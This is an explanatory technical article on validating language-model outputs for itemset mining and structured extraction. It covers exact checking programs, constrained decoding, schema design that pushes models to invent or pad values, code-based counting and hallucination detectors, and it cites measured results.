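Before the check, another program has to convert the model's text into sets, and a careless conversion creates its own errors. For example, Python capitalizes its truth value "False", so a model asked for a Python set may capitalize the "false" in the eggs column, and the function would then report the item as absent from the table. Converting everything to lower case avoids this. If the same value appears in several columns, each item also needs its column name, as in "eggs: yes".

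For records, the program should compare each returned record with whole rows of the table. If it looked up each value separately, it would accept a rabbit with two legs, because both values appear in the table, though in different rows. It also has to check that each record meets the user's condition and look for duplicates.

Documents are harder to check than tables because they have no rows. One common check is to search the source for the text of each entry, but Barali and Paudel report that about half of the extra entries in their models' lists would pass it. For example, one model listed the sign-off "Thanks, Alan" as a request, and those exact words are in the email. This check has the same flaw as testing an itemset only for items missing from the table, which would let {2, carnivore} through.

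### Filtering removes false itemsets but not omissions

Deleting Gemini 2 Flash Thinking's 18 false itemsets for the true-value table raises its precision from 89% to 100%. Its recall stays at 61%, because deletion can't add anything. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model and table | Precision before filtering | Precision after filtering | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
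| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking, true | 89% | 100% | 61% |
| o3-mini, true | 96% | 100% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, true | 87% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, hashed | 76% | 100% | 98% |

Someone who plans to filter should therefore choose the model and prompt with the highest recall, even if the raw output looks worse, as it does for Llama with the hashed table.

A program can recover some omitted itemsets. By the Apriori principle, once the program has confirmed that {4, hot, yes, false, indeed} is frequent, it can add all 31 non-empty subsets without counting any of them. The other frequent itemset of length 5, which has "omnivore" in place of "4", also has 31 subsets, 15 of which are already on the list. Together the two produce all 47 frequent itemsets.

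But the program can't determine from those two itemsets whether the list is complete. To rule out any other frequent itemset, it has to search the remaining candidates, as Apriori does. A program that can confirm that the model's answer is complete can therefore produce the answer without the model.

Omitted records can be easier to find when the condition depends on a single cell. A program can list every omnivore in the animal table by reading one cell in each row, which reveals any the model left out. It can't do this for a condition that depends on meaning, such as "complaints that sound angry". There it can confirm that each returned complaint exists, but not that the model found all the angry ones.

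### Blocking tokens while the model writes

Constrained decoding prevents some errors by blocking any token that would break a given format. Developers usually describe the format in a schema for JSON, a common text format for data. The schema specifies the fields, their types and sometimes a fixed list of permitted values, called an enum.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the mechanism. At step t, the model gives each token v in its vocabulary a score, z_v. From the text so far, the software works out the set M_t of tokens that could still lead to valid output. It sets every other token's score to minus infinity, so the probabilities become:

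p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_{u ∈ M_t} exp(z_u) if v is in M_t, and p(v) = 0 otherwise

If the schema permits only the 14 values in the animal table, a model that has just written an "f" at the start of an item can continue to "fox" or "false" but not to "feathers". However, as the formula shows, blocking tokens doesn't change the relative odds of those that remain, so a wrong but permitted value that was more likely than the correct one will still be more likely.

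For pairs from the animal table, stricter formats leave these possibilities:

| What the format allows | Possible pairs | Frequent pairs | Wrong pairs | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two values from the table | 91 | 14 | 77 | 85% |
| Two values from different columns | 80 | 14 | 66 | 83% |
| Two values that occur together in some row | 58 | 14 | 44 | 76% |
| Two values that occur together in at least two rows | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0% |

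(The last column is the share of allowed pairs that are wrong, not a prediction of how often a model would choose one.)

An output format that allows only the table's values rules out items that aren't in it, but most of the remaining pairs are wrong. A schema can easily bar pairs from the same column by giving each column a field that holds one value, but this removes only 11 wrong pairs. A third format, which allows only combinations that appear in the table, still leaves all 44 pairs that fall below the threshold. If most of Llama's false itemsets came from miscounting the fox's row, none of these three formats would have blocked them.

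The fourth format would, but building it means solving the task. To find the pairs that occur, a program goes through the 21 pairs in each row, 84 in total, and finds 58 different ones. If it also counts how often each pair occurs, it can produce the reference answer, the 14 pairs that occur at least twice, without the model.

A list of permitted combinations can also be too long for a schema. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* gives a maximum of 1,000 enum values per schema, and in shopping data, just 46 products form 1,035 pairs.

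An output format can force an error. The animal table has no frequent itemset of length 6, so if a user asks for itemsets of that length and the schema requires at least one entry, the model can't answer correctly in that format.

### Valid formats with false contents

The companies that sell constrained decoding don't claim that it makes answers true. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises output that matches the schema, with the right types and all required fields. Google's *Structured outputs* advises developers to validate the values in every answer and to plan for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs". OpenAI acknowledges that its structured outputs can contain mistakes. Outputs can also be incomplete, because an answer that reaches the token limit is cut off.

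Recent tests show that a model's answer can have the right format but the wrong content. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) gave 14 tasks to five small open models. Between 79% and 100% of each model's answers matched the schema without constrained decoding, and all of them did with it. The constraint also corrected content where the only fault was the data type, as when two models had written prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers.

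Other faults remained. Qwen3-0.6B was supposed to search the web and send an email, but with or without constraints it requested only the search. The schema required at least one action, so requesting only the search was valid. Llama 3.2 1B requested both actions and got full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan points out that the scoring for these tasks measured only whether the required parts were present. The high scores under constrained decoding therefore overstate how good the contents were.

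*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, with and without a schema, on tool calls, in which a model outputs a function name and arguments for software to run. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls without a schema, and adding one changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the share of valid calls rose by 15.5 points but accuracy rose by only 5.5, which suggests most of the newly valid calls were still wrong.

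The errors that remain are much like those in the itemset task. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives an example in which the model chose a permitted but wrong value, which resembles {4, omnivore}. In another example, the model left out an optional argument whose value it could have inferred, which resembles an omission in the itemset task.

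A strict format may also prevent a model from writing out partial results before it answers. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) raises this concern about small models, which may need that step. Shan and colleagues found that models counted much more accurately when they wrote out their working. A schema could allow for this by putting a free-text field for the counts before the list of itemsets. OpenAI says its models produce fields in schema order, so the model would write its counts first. Neither paper tested this on itemsets.

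### Fields and lists that a model has to fill

Required fields can make a model invent values, but developers' tools often make fields required. OpenAI's system requires developers to mark every field as required, though they can allow a field to be "null", meaning it has no value. When Anthropic's Java software derives a schema from a program's data types, it marks every field as required, even if the developer labelled it optional. OpenAI warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and suggests telling the model to return empty values in that case.

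Letting a model leave a field empty helps only if the model uses that option. Usman, who asked models about the mood of replies they couldn't see, also tried a schema that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field. With this schema, GPT-5.5 never invented an answer and Claude Opus 4.8 invented one in 9% of trials. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90% of trials, and the nine open-weight models in 60% to 100%.

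The schema wasn't the main cause of the invented moods for most of these models. Sonnet and eight of the nine open-weight models also invented a mood in at least 82% of their free-text answers. GPT-5.5 was the clear exception, inventing a mood almost only when the fields were required.

Usman then used constrained decoding so that "insufficient evidence" or an empty value was always available. In about 200 trials, five open-weight models never chose either for the mood, the themes or the sample reaction. But they chose "insufficient evidence" 12 times for a less important field, so they could write it. An instruction not to infer the mood also failed with four of six models when the fields were required, though Usman ran only ten trials per model.

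The type of field matters too. In another test, the input was a support ticket for an untranscribed phone call. GPT-5.5 picked a mood for the customer from a fixed list in all 20 trials, but in the free-text field for a quotation it wrote that none was available. So a diet field that accepts only "herbivore", "omnivore" and "carnivore", for example, should have a fourth option for "not stated".

Minimum list lengths cause similar trouble. Of 9,542 real schemas that Barali and Paudel cite, 7.7% require at least one entry in some list, which is impossible to satisfy truthfully if the document has none. They tested several remedies:

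- Adding a line to the prompt saying that fewer entries are fine removed the effect of the minimum on average, but the models then missed more true entries.
- Allowing "N/A" when the decoder enforced the minimum reduced the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%.
- Replacing the minimum with "up to" a number still led to more overlong lists than giving no number (42.7% against 34.5%).

The simplest remedy is to leave the minimum out.

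Asking the model again after an invalid answer can make things worse. Many programs send the model the error message and request a new answer. The system in *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (2025) retries automatically when an answer doesn't match the schema, which often corrects problems such as text in place of a number. But if the error is that a list is too short and the document has nothing more to list, the model can fix it only by adding false entries. In Barali and Paudel's test, retrying raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of padded lists from 10.0% to 69.0%. The checking program can delete false itemsets without asking the model again.

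### Having a program do the counting

A model that can run code can write a short program or call an existing miner such as Apriori instead of counting the rows itself. The counts will then be exact for whatever data and settings the program receives. Running Python was enough for perfect accuracy in *User as Code*, but not in *SleuthBench*, where the models also had to work out what to calculate. Chadimová and colleagues banned code, so their experiment doesn't show how much it would have helped.

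The program can still be wrong, and a small mistake can change many results. These three are easy to make with the animal table:

| Mistake in the program | Effect |
|---|---|
| It sets the threshold at 0.02, or 2%, when two of four rows is 0.5 | It accepts all 58 pairs that occur, 44 of them false |
| It reads the header line as a fifth row, with a threshold of 50% | Itemsets now need three rows, so it omits 24 of the 47 |
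| It analyses only text columns and skips the number of legs | It omits all 16 frequent itemsets that contain "4" |

The checking function would catch the first mistake but not the other two, which leave only correct itemsets in the output. A better safeguard is to run the program first on a small table with a known answer, such as the animal table, where each of these mistakes changes the total from 47.

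The model can also misreport a correct result when it copies the program's output into its reply. Sánchez Pérez and colleagues found no such errors in their system's answers, so this may be rare with a good system. Software can avoid the risk by showing the program's output directly and keeping the model's comments separate.

Giving the model a fixed, tested function to call is safer. *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* does this for plant data instead of having a model write database queries. For itemsets, the function would need only the table, a threshold and a length. The model could still enter the wrong threshold, but a user can check two numbers much more easily than a program.

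Another option is to have a classical miner find the patterns and the model interpret them, as in Liu and Kashima's system, DiSARM. GPT-5.1 can't add a false rule there, because it only gives each rule a score from 1 to 5 for how surprising it is and a sentence of explanation. When the researchers removed the rating step, the share of rules that passed the final test stayed about the same, so the step did no clear harm to reliability.

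The ratings have no exact check. Liu and Kashima compared human ratings of 170 rules with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model they used to judge the final results, and found a correlation of 0.72. That is fairly close agreement, but it applies to Gemini's scores and not to GPT-5.1's, which determined which rules DiSARM preferred. The test also didn't cover GPT-5.1's explanations, so a rule with exact counts could still come with a false explanation of why customers buy the products together.

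### When no exact check exists

Some outputs can't be checked by counting. If a model summarizes the animal table by calling the platypus the odd one out, a program can look up the relevant cells but can't determine whether the summary is fair. Researchers have trained language models to detect hallucinations in text like this.

Xu and colleagues, who proposed the 11 HAD categories, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 90,000 examples to detect hallucinations. It marks the false passage, names the type of error and suggests a correction. On the researchers' own test set of 2,248 outputs, half of them containing hallucinations, it correctly classified outputs as containing a hallucination or not 89.1% of the time. It identified the right category, or correctly found no error, 83.1% of the time.

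That test was probably easier than real use because the detector had been trained on very similar errors. GPT-4o inserted the errors in both the training data and the test set. On other researchers' test sets, the detector did better than most of the alternatives, but its accuracy was lower on general instructions from a benchmark called HaluEval.

Even 89.1% would be poor for itemsets. Suppose a detector judged each itemset separately and was wrong about 10.9% of the correct ones and 10.9% of the false ones. This would be the effect on Llama's answers for the true-value table:

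| Method | Correct itemsets kept | False itemsets kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 194 | 30 | 87% | 83% |
| Detector with 89.1% accuracy | about 173 | about 3 | 98% | 74% |
| Exact check | 194 | 0 | 100% | 83% |

The detector would remove most of the false itemsets but also about 21 correct ones. Its real accuracy on itemsets is unknown because Xu and colleagues didn't train or test it on that task.

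Detectors are better suited to checking prose, such as a summary of a table or a description written from records, than facts that a model has recalled from memory. HAD's F1 score was only 36% for wrongly recalled facts and 27% for wrong inferences about facts, often because it labelled a false statement as correct. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of background knowledge. If a model writes a table of countries and populations from memory, it would therefore be better to check the figures against a reliable source than to ask a second model that may not know them either.
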